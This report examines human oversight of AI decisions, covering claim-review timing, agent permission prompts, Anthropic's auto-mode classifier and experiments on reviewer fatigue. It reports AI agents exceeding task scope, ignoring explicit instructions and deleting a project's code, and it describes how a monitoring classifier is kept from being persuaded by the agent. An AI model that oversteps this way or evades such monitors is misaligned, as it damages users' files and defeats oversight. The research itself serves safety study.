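The benefits office could use the same method to decide how many claims an officer should review. Suppose its software proposes to suspend a payment because the claimant seems to have declared too little in wages. All the figures in this example are invented. Five trained officers review a set of typical claims, including some with seeded errors, and average six minutes each:

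| Step | What the screen must show | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the proposal | The alleged overpayment and the reason for it | 1:00 |
| Check the payroll record | The employer's figure and the dates it covers | 1:30 |
| Check the bank statement | Wages received in the same period | 1:30 |
| Compare with the policy | The relevant rule and its exceptions | 1:15 |
| Decide and record the reason | What will happen to the payment | 0:45 |
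| Total | | 6:00 |

To set the margin, the office looks for the single credible mistake that takes longest to correct, and decides that it is checking both records for the wrong month. An officer who notices the mistake before turning to the policy must repeat both checks, which takes three minutes. With this margin, the average officer needs nine minutes per claim. An average officer who spends six hours of a seven-hour day on reviews can therefore review 360 ÷ 9 = 40 claims a day.

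But the five officers' individual averages are 5:00, 5:30, 5:45, 6:15 and 7:30 minutes. With the margin, the slowest officer needs 10.5 minutes per claim, so a limit of 40 claims a day would fail the NRC's requirement that every crew finish within the time available. The highest limit all five could meet is 34 claims a day, since 360 minutes ÷ 10.5 is about 34.3. At that limit, the office would need six officers for the 200 claims that one officer handles at 126 seconds each. It could also set a separate limit for each officer, as laboratories do for people who read cervical smears.

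The result depends heavily on the margin. If the office instead doubled the average time, as the fire panel recommended, it would allow 12 minutes per claim and the limit would be 30 claims a day. The office can use this calculation to plan its staffing, whereas a reading-time floor shows only that a review was too fast to be complete. An inspector can also ask to see the trials behind the calculation.

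The warning about shared power supplies applies here too. If the same AI system summarises the payroll record and the bank statement, a single misreading could appear in both summaries, and the officer would see two sources that agree. The screen should therefore show the original documents.

### Who controls the time available

The time available in a reactor depends largely on physics, whereas a manager sets it in the benefits office. A proposal to suspend a payment can usually wait until the next day while the claimant keeps receiving money. If officers need 10 minutes to review a proposal and have two, the office can hire more people or have the software make fewer proposals. Waiting can still harm claimants in some cases, such as Universal Credit advances, which DWP withholds until a caseworker decides.

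The advice to "automate the action if there is no margin" would also be dangerous if the office took it to mean approving proposals without an officer. In a plant, the automatic system takes over the protective action, such as shutting a valve. The approver's protective action is to stop a wrong proposal, so the equivalent would be software that holds every proposal nobody has had time to review. A technical limit on how much of a payment the AI system can stop would be one equivalent of a fire barrier.

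### Tasks that nobody can rehearse

*Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation using NUREG-1852, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would handle. Plants can prepare this thoroughly because they know most of the tasks in advance. An organisation couldn't do the same for every proposal from an AI agent that edits a database in the morning and drafts a contract in the afternoon.

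The benefits office could still group similar proposals. The NRC lets one demonstration stand for other actions if the steps, timing and surroundings are similar enough. The office could time wage disputes separately from housing costs, and base each limit on the harder cases in the group. It should also run the trials over whole days, because an officer repeats the same five steps 34 times a day, while a plant crew may rarely have to pull those fuses. The NRC also warns that operators of highly automated plants may become inattentive when they have little to do but watch, and an officer whose software is nearly always right may too.

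Success is also easier to see in a plant, where the crew can check the valve's position and the flow of water after the operator closes it. An officer who approves a wrong suspension has nothing comparable to show the mistake. Without the seeded errors in its trials, the office might base its limit on officers who work quickly and miss many errors.

The method works least well for errors that nobody has listed. In a fire, the time margin covers unexpected delays, such as a locked door, but the operator still knows which valve to close. Suppose the AI system has attached to a claim the payroll record and bank statement of another person with the same name. The two documents agree, the policy applies, and the officer completes all five steps and approves the suspension. Doubling the time for those steps wouldn't help, because none of them involves checking whose documents they are.

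NUREG-0711 partly addresses this by requiring designers to study problems in earlier plants and interview the people who worked there before settling the tasks for a new one. The benefits office could likewise review appeals and talk to experienced officers, then add an identity check to the list and time the task again. The office would still miss the first error of any new kind unless an officer had time to look beyond the list.

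## AI agents that ask permission: frequent prompts and what they show

Most of the tasks people do at a nuclear plant can be rehearsed, but an AI agent's work is too varied to rehearse in full. In one afternoon it may rename files, install a program and send an email, in an order that depends on what it finds along the way. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before they act. The user becomes an approver, sometimes answering hundreds of requests in a session while trying to do their own work.

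### How an agent works through a task

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as repeating three steps. It plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, and observes the result. A language model does the planning. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. The harness can also hold an action until the user answers a permission prompt.

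To fix a failing test in a program, an agent might read four files, change one, run the tests, read the error message, change a second file and run the tests again. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by default, the company's programming agent originally asked before every file change and every command it ran. Under that default, this task produces four prompts, one for each file change and each test run.

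A typical prompt shows the exact command and lets the user approve or reject it. The user can usually also approve all later commands of the same kind, which reduces the number of prompts but means that nobody looks at those commands.

### The same two words, with different effects

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A user had asked it to replace the word "hello" in one file. The prompt showed a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched the file for both the old and the new word. The user had to work out from the code that all this changed only one word. The user could also choose not to be asked again about the command that edits files in place, which would have let the agent edit other files in the same way without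 asking.

Short commands can be harder to judge than long ones. Programmers who use the language Rust run "cargo build" many times a day to assemble a program. If the program relies on a package that an attacker has tampered with, the package's script can read the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and change command-line settings during the build. The permission prompt shows "cargo build" whether or not this happens.

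Both words are relevant to the decision, so the information density is about as high as it can be. But studying them for ten minutes would teach an approver nothing about the package. The approver would have to inspect the package itself, which could take hours, or run the command somewhere it could do no harm and see what it did.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by an agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness not yet shown to cause damage. The researchers labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

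Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode" after "you only live once". In 31, the prompt was uninformative. At least six cases involved both. The model's own mistakes contributed to 168 cases and failures of the harness to 218. Some cases had more than one of these causes. In one case, a user told an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

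In the 80 cases with automatic approval, no approver looked at the action, so these cases don't show that people review badly. Zhong and colleagues argue that constant prompts drive users to switch them off, which is plausible, but counting causes can't prove it. Nor can we calculate a failure rate from the reports, because people post when an agent wipes their drive but seldom when a prompt leads them to stop it.

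The reports show that noticing harm after the agent has acted helps little. Where the report made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but 40% of the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

### Approving effects instead of commands

Zhong and colleagues want the approver to see which files an action has read, changed, deleted or renamed. The command often doesn't reveal this, so they let the agent run it before the approver decides. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps every change in a holding area and leaves the user's real files unchanged until the user accepts the result.

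In one of the researchers' illustrations, an agent runs a malicious script. Afterwards, the user sees that the script has added an attacker's key to the list of keys that can open the computer, deleted a security log, and replaced a settings file with itself. A user can read these three lines in a few seconds and reject all the changes. The user would have learned much less from the script's name, unless it was as revealing as "evil.sh", the name the researchers use.

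YoloFS asks for permission before an agent reads a sensitive file, because undoing a change doesn't help once a secret has leaked. The prompt names the file and the operation, whatever command the agent used. This also closes a loophole in harnesses that block particular commands, where an agent that can't use the normal delete command can often delete the same file with a line of Python.

The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent saw the list of effects, recognised the damage and undid it. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the task, so only the user could still reject them. A hurried user might make the same mistake. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, and interrupted the user less often.

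The method works only for effects that the file system can hold back. It can't recall an email, a bank transfer or a change to a database on someone else's server. For those, the harness would have to predict the effect before the user approves it, and the prediction may be wrong.

### How many prompts people approve

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The rise could mean that people have become less attentive, that the agent proposes fewer bad actions, or that different people now use it.

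A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, and neither did the Polish job centre clerks' low override rate. If 3% of proposals are wrong, a perfect approver will approve the other 97%.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may be right, but plans also leave more room for differences in taste. A programmer may reject a sound plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, but they would rarely have a similar reason to reject a command that runs the tests.

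The 97% approval rate also excludes prompts that users have silenced. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. If people mostly silence routine prompts, the ones they still see should be riskier than average, which makes a 3% rejection rate look somewhat worse.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that this share rises above 40% by 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work between the user's messages.

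Anthropic concludes that experienced users are changing from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which isn't necessarily giving up oversight. The figures are consistent with this, though interruptions rise partly because users who have turned the prompts off can no longer stop the agent by answering "no". Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm.

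### A dangerous command among the routine ones

A test with seeded errors can distinguish careful approvers from careless ones, and Anthropic has run such a test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it would not run anything dangerous.

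Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how long testers looked at each prompt, so it is unclear whether those who rejected the command had read more slowly.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose. Programmers may be more careful with their own projects, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them. Anthropic was also announcing a replacement for permission prompts, so it had a commercial interest in showing that prompts don't work. But the failure rate was 86% on commands that were meant to be obvious, and prompts wouldn't look like a reliable safeguard even if the true rate were much lower.

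The replacement, called auto mode, is a classifier, a second AI model that checks each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to prompting the user for permission.

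The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Adding the omitted material back made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. People might react differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that an approver who sees more will judge better.

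The classifier missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) may not intend it to overwrite the project's shared history. If the agent asked, the user could settle the question in a second. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

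### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents demand too much of their overseers and also make them worse at the job. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when needed.

On their account, this happens with agents in several steps. Most prompts are routine, so users answer them quickly out of habit and find it hard to switch to careful reasoning in the middle of a task. Because the agent does the work, users also lose touch with the project and get out of practice. A programmer who has not written the code then struggles to find even a simple fault in it.

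Developers often train and evaluate agents on users' reactions. If a tired user approves a plan because it sounds confident, and the developer counts the approval as a success, training will favour plans that sound confident and are easy to skim. Later users will then find it even easier to approve plans without thinking.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse as the prompts accumulated, which supports the claim about fatigue. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, in one session, so the study can't show whether anyone loses skill over months. Mitchell and colleagues cite programmers' own accounts, as well as early research that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, though writing an essay is very different from approving a command. They present the training loop as a possibility, not something they have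 observed.

Their remedies fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments, such as having users write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking what evidence would change their mind.
- Fewer and better decisions, with clear limits on what the agent may do alone, related actions grouped together, and automatic checks for anything that needs no judgement.
- Monitoring of the reviewers, including seeded errors and checks on whether review time is falling while the approval rate stays the same.
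- Training, which includes regularly doing the underlying task without AI.
- Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts.
- Roles in which the approver doesn't benefit from saying yes and has no output target to meet.

The paper recommends combining these measures, since no single one is enough. The first two groups depend on each other. A question that takes 30 seconds to answer would add two and a half minutes to a day with five prompts, but 100 minutes to a day with 200, and users would soon type anything to get past it. The paper also acknowledges that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may dislike systems that stop them from relying on AI.

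Mitchell and colleagues answer three alternative views, including the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This difference is real, but experienced users of Claude Code do seem to adapt in some way, since they interrupt more often. We don't know whether they interrupt at the right moments.

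The authors partly agree with the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and several of their own remedies are better tools. But they argue that explanations can be wrong, that people rarely read them closely, and that no screen design will help someone who has been approving actions for six hours. Anthropic's figures partly support them. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when fatigue should matter least, so rest alone wouldn't be enough either.

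The third view is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that laws and safety policies require oversight now. They add that a common alignment method uses human ratings, which are only as good as the raters' attention.

### Sending the approver fewer cases

If each request makes the person's next decision a little worse, designers need to account for the number of requests. Researchers have long studied "learning to defer", in which software decides some cases itself and sends the rest to a person. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing methods assume the person is equally accurate all day, and introduces FALCON, a method that does not make that assumption.

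FALCON counts the cases it has sent to the person. For each new case, it uses the count and the case itself to choose whether to decide alone or pass the case on. It learns by trial and error which choices lead to the most correct answers over a whole session, within limits on the person's workload. It may therefore handle a moderately hard case itself early on, to keep the person fresh for a harder one later.

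The researchers model the person's accuracy with a curve. It rises briefly while the person warms up, and then declines:

accuracy after *n* cases = *b* + (*p* − *b*) ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*n* − *m*)))

Here *p* is the peak accuracy, *b* is the accuracy a tired person falls to, *m* is the number of cases after which half the decline has happened, and *k* is how abrupt the decline is. In one of their examples, *p* is 95%, *b* is 50%, *k* is 0.09, and *m* is halfway through the session. In a session of 200 cases, accuracy is then about 94% after 60 cases, 73% after 100 and 51% after 140.

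FALCON did better than four older methods on all four image sets the researchers tried. When they simulated people who tire quickly, its accuracy averaged 71.7% across every way of dividing the work between person and machine, compared with 67.5% for the best older method. Dividing the work brought little benefit when the simulated people barely tired.

These experiments used simulated people, though the researchers took one fatigue curve from a 1997 study of radiologists, whose recall (the share of positive cases they correctly picked out) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms. FALCON also beat the other methods with that curve. But in the model, every case is equally tiring and nobody recovers before the next day, so it can't be used to estimate how much breaks help.

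### An example with invented numbers

FALCON determines who makes a decision, whereas a permission prompt is a request to approve a decision the agent has already made. Fatigue can have a similar effect in both cases. Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions in a day, including 20 harmful ones spread evenly over the day. The approver catches 90% of the harmful actions in the first 50 prompts, 80% in the next 50, 60% in the third 50, and 40% in the last 50.

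Assume also that a filter can rank the actions by risk. The riskiest 100 include 17 of the harmful actions, and the riskiest 50 include 12. These harmful actions are spread evenly too. Any action the filter doesn't send to the approver goes ahead.

| Prompts sent | Harmful actions among them | Caught | Missed by the approver | Never sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 13.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 17 | 14.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
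| 50 | 12 | 10.8 | 1.2 | 8 |

(The middle row is rounded.) Sending the approver half the prompts catches about one more harmful action than sending all of them, even though three harmful actions go ahead without review. Sending a quarter catches fewer than sending all of them, because the approver's extra alertness doesn't make up for the eight harmful actions they never see.

The gain depends on how many harmful actions the filter sends to the approver. With 100 prompts, the approver catches an average of 85% of the harmful actions they see, so the filter must include at least 16 of the 20 to beat the 13.5 caught when every prompt is sent. A filter that picked 100 actions at random would include an average of only ten, and the approver would catch 8.5. Hiring a second approver would help more than the filter in this example. If each reviewed 100 of the 200 prompts, together they would catch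 17.

When an agent needs an answer before it can continue, its approver also has to review actions in the order of the task and can't take the riskiest first, as a benefits office can with its claims. If the officer reviewed the riskiest 100 claims first and the others afterwards, with the same catch rates, they would catch 14.5 errors in the first half of the day and another 1.5 in the second. Withholding the safer claims from review wouldn't catch any more errors, since tiredness in the afternoon can't affect reviews finished that morning.

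When approvers catch as small a share of harmful actions as Anthropic's testers did, sending them fewer prompts barely raises the number they catch. If they catch 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, they will catch 1.6 of the 20 harmful actions when they see every prompt, and about two when they see only the 50 riskiest. Catching many more would require better prompts.

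### Approving a plan

An agent can prompt the user less often by asking them to approve a plan and then carrying it out. The user makes one decision instead of dozens and can spend several minutes on it. They are probably already thinking about the task when the agent asks.

However, the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In 50 of the 290 cases in the file-damage study, the agent went beyond the scope of its task, and in 38 it ignored explicit instructions. A plan to "remove the temporary files" would have looked fine to almost any approver. Plan approval therefore needs something to enforce the plan, such as a file system that blocks changes outside the folders named in the plan.

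*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes approving rules that apply to many tasks. Its example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, sorting messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining minor requests dozens of times an hour. If the agent handled 40 messages an hour and each review took 126 seconds, the researcher would need 84 minutes to review an hour of its work.

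Baum and colleagues describe an approach in which a researcher writes down in advance what an agent may do, what it must keep confidential, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the researcher inspects the logs and revises the rules. They might notice, for example, that the agent told a journalist about unpublished work, and add a rule that it must forward all messages from journalists to the researcher. Baum and colleagues consider this approach arguably compatible with Article 14 of the EU AI Act. They don't want it to replace intervention during a task, since the rules determine when the agent must ask.

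This puts the researcher's time where it can influence many decisions, but the first journalist will already have received the reply. It also relies on the researcher reading the logs, which is easy to postpone when nothing seems wrong.

### Grouping requests

In batch review, the agent finishes a piece of work and then shows the user all the changes together. Seeing related changes side by side can reveal a mistake that no single prompt would, such as a function renamed in nine files but not in the tenth. Batch review also interrupts the user less.

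Batching actions for approval doesn't reduce the amount to read, though. If the changes come to 2,000 words, reading them takes more than eight minutes at an ordinary speed. A user who approves them in 20 seconds has reviewed them about as poorly as Cigna's doctors reportedly reviewed denials in batches of 50. The user must also still be able to undo the actions in the batch, because otherwise they are only being told what has already happened.

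### Asking only about irreversible or high-stakes acts

If the user can reverse most actions, the agent could ask in advance only about the rest. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 250 actions would ask about two of them, and the user could spend five minutes on each. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, which Anthropic could only partly check. About half of the actions were in software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

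Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file can be undone only if there is a copy. Reading a password changes nothing on the computer, but the agent's exposure to it can't be undone. In the correspondence example, every email the agent sends is irreversible, so a rule requiring approval for irreversible actions would again have the researcher approving dozens of messages an hour. That agent also needs a rule based on the stakes, which would let it confirm a meeting without approval but not accept a job offer.

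Under Singapore's framework for AI agents, organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval, especially before sensitive actions. The four triggers are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits that users have set themselves. These triggers determine when a person must review an action, but not what the person should see or how long the review should take. In a report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues warn that when several agents are at work, oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. The department published the report in August 2026 without committing itself to any policy.

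Some products already separate actions by risk. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser, the agent asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. The watching requirement is unusual because it asks for continuous attention instead of a click, which is tiring in a different way from answering repeated prompts.

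Many developers and policymakers also want approval requirements to loosen as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if they judge reliability by outcomes, such as how many of the agent's changes people later had to reverse. Approval rates would be a poor substitute, because a 97% approval rate would seem to justify more freedom even if the agent's users, like Anthropic's testers, would have approved most of the dangerous commands too.

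## Experiments on reviewers: whether more time and more information catch more errors

Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but that result doesn't show whether more time or a better prompt would have helped. Finding out requires an experiment that changes only the time or the information. Several researchers have run such experiments, usually with simpler decisions than approving a command.

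### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

At the start, the physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer from the AI. In the final stage the AI was always wrong, so a physician could be right only by rejecting its answer. Their 58% accuracy in that stage therefore means they rejected at least 58% of its answers. Yet only six of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked them directly. Many seem to have disagreed with the AI repeatedly without concluding that it had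 failed.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should monitor a system for malfunctions as well as judge its outputs. A reviewer who sees one case at a time may attribute each disagreement with the system to the details of that case. An organisation that logs overrides can notice a failing system more easily, because the override rate would rise sharply. According to Neely, the study also suggests that organisations should look for patterns across thousands of decisions.

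The final stage was unusually hard. The researchers deliberately mismatched the sound and the visual display, so the physicians' own evidence was contradictory too. The AI also failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice, and 38% of the participants were still in training. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

In one experiment, one group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. This didn't improve their performance, and in the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. In other experiments, forming a view first did improve performance.

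### Seconds added and seconds taken away

A minimum review time only helps if people use the extra time to think. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues came close to testing one. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, based on an AI's prediction and ten facts, such as absences and past failures. The workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and could not move on early. The researchers seeded errors in eight of the 36 cases by reversing a correct AI prediction.

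The workers rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Each extra second raised the rejection rate by about one percentage point, although the data fit anything from 0.1 to 1.8 points. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time available, so workers probably spent part of the longer period waiting.

A second experiment, with 479 people, used the AI's own mistakes. The researchers gave the AI only seven facts about each student, while participants saw all ten. Two groups got 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the rest. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low.

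| What participants got | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI prediction | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI prediction, equal time for every case | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI prediction, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| The same, and a label giving the AI's confidence | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

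Seeing a wrong AI prediction lowered people's accuracy by about 24 percentage points, even when they had the same 25 seconds. Their accuracy was about one point higher with 25 seconds than when every case got 17.5 seconds. People did better when they were also told that the AI's confidence was low, but no group was told this without getting the extra time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from that of the time.

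The type of error may explain why time helped more in the first experiment. When researchers reverse a correct prediction, the student's record usually contradicts the reversed prediction, and a careful reader can see this. The AI's own mistakes often come from a misleading record, which may mislead a person too.

Researchers have also studied the effect of giving people less time. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people use a set of logical rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the conditions used on-screen timers to push people to answer quickly.

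| | AI's answer first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong or second-best answer, no timers | 41% | 36% |
| Followed a wrong or second-best answer, timers | 59% | 44% |
| Average time per puzzle, no timers | 76 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average time per puzzle, timers | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Average score out of 1, no timers | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Average score out of 1, timers | 0.74 | 0.76 |

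When people saw the AI's answer first, the timers made them much more likely to follow it when they shouldn't have. Their average score hardly fell, because following the AI was usually right, while the score of people without any AI dropped from 0.66 to 0.51. A manager who looked only at the final accuracy could conclude that halving the review time had done little harm, even though the reviewers had become much less useful as a check.

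In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed shifts. Time pressure did not significantly increase their reliance on bad advice, apparently because people who had worked with a timer kept much the same pace after it was removed. If the same happens at work, an office that relaxes its quotas may not see careful reviews return immediately.

Time pressure can also make each mistake worse without making mistakes more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The most important criterion was whether an estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level needed for one type of DNA test.

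The experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) both with and without the countdown. In those cases, they were off by an average of 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it, though this comparison is rough because there were only 19 cases in each condition. But across all estimates, they moved significantly closer to the AI's number with the countdown.

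The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average but caused more wrong decisions around the 25% threshold, which determines what happens next. There, it led them to overturn 38 correct judgments and correct only 29 wrong ones.

Reviewers who take longer do not always review better, so an inspector who sees only logged times might mistake slow reviewers for careful ones. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which clinical annotators spent more time on cases with wrong AI suggestions but were still less accurate on them than on other cases. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who read the most persuasive explanations took much longer to respond but were no more accurate overall.

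### When more information makes reviewers worse

Reviewers with plenty of time can still overlook a mistake because what is on the screen distracts them from it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple statistical model.

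All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and distance from the subway, and the same predicted price. Some also saw how the model calculated that price, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom. The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000, far too much for a one-bedroom apartment.

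People who saw the $350,000 figure stayed closer to the inflated price than people with the black box, though the figure might seem to make this mistake easier to catch. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices, run in case New York's had confused people, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected information overload, in which people miss something important because they have too much to take in. To test this, they added a message to some screens saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone's estimates improved, and those who saw the model's workings no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. The difference also disappeared in an experiment where people estimated all the prices before learning anything about the model.

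The eight facts already contained the information people missed. Showing them the model's workings gave them more to read about the model, while the warning directed their attention back to the apartment. On the imaginary dosing screen, the note that the patient's weight was 14 months old would similarly direct attention to the patient. A long account of the software's training might draw attention away from the patient, even though the FDA recommends disclosing such information.

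Such a warning is possible only if a person or another program can detect that a case is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find outliers. This model would miss some, and reviewers might look less carefully at cases without a warning.

Explanations of individual answers have a mixed record as well. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, different explanations changed how often people relied on the AI but not how accurate their decisions were. People were best at telling the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions led both groups into mistakes, whether the AI gave only a label, written reasoning or highlighted passages. When the AI gave only a label and was wrong, tutors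 were also wrong in 66% of cases and online workers in about 76%.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. When they also saw explanations, it was 63.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations came from the same biased model, which may be why they revealed so little of the bias.

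Some explanations do help. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites five earlier studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking an answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In other work it cites, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and fewest when they saw all of it.

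This can be reconciled with the apartment experiments because the reviewers saw different kinds of information. A reader can follow a complete solution step by step and find the line where it goes wrong. Knowing that a model adds $350,000 per bathroom doesn't reveal a mistake unless the reader also thinks about how many bathrooms a one-bedroom apartment should have. Similarly, "high risk, based on 40 factors" would give the benefits officer little to check, but the officer could check "Counted £1,200 in wages twice, on 3 and 4 May" in seconds if it came with a link to the bank statement.

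### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The most common version has them record their own judgment before they see the AI's.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested 199 people, comparing three designs that force users to think about an AI's answer with two ordinary explanations. The forcing designs significantly reduced reliance on the AI's wrong answers. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

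*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger effect. In the study, 240 trainee teachers in China read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched an expert panel's answer, and half contained a plausible error. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished every task. The misleading recommendation treated the pupil's silence as a lack of engagement.

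| | Judged first | Saw the recommendation first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct, with good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as a third group that had no AI, so they avoided most of the harm. The difference with good advice was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss from judging first.

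Physicians in the heart-sound study did worse when they judged before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of clinicians making diagnoses, the order made no significant difference overall. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% without AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing did not reduce bias.

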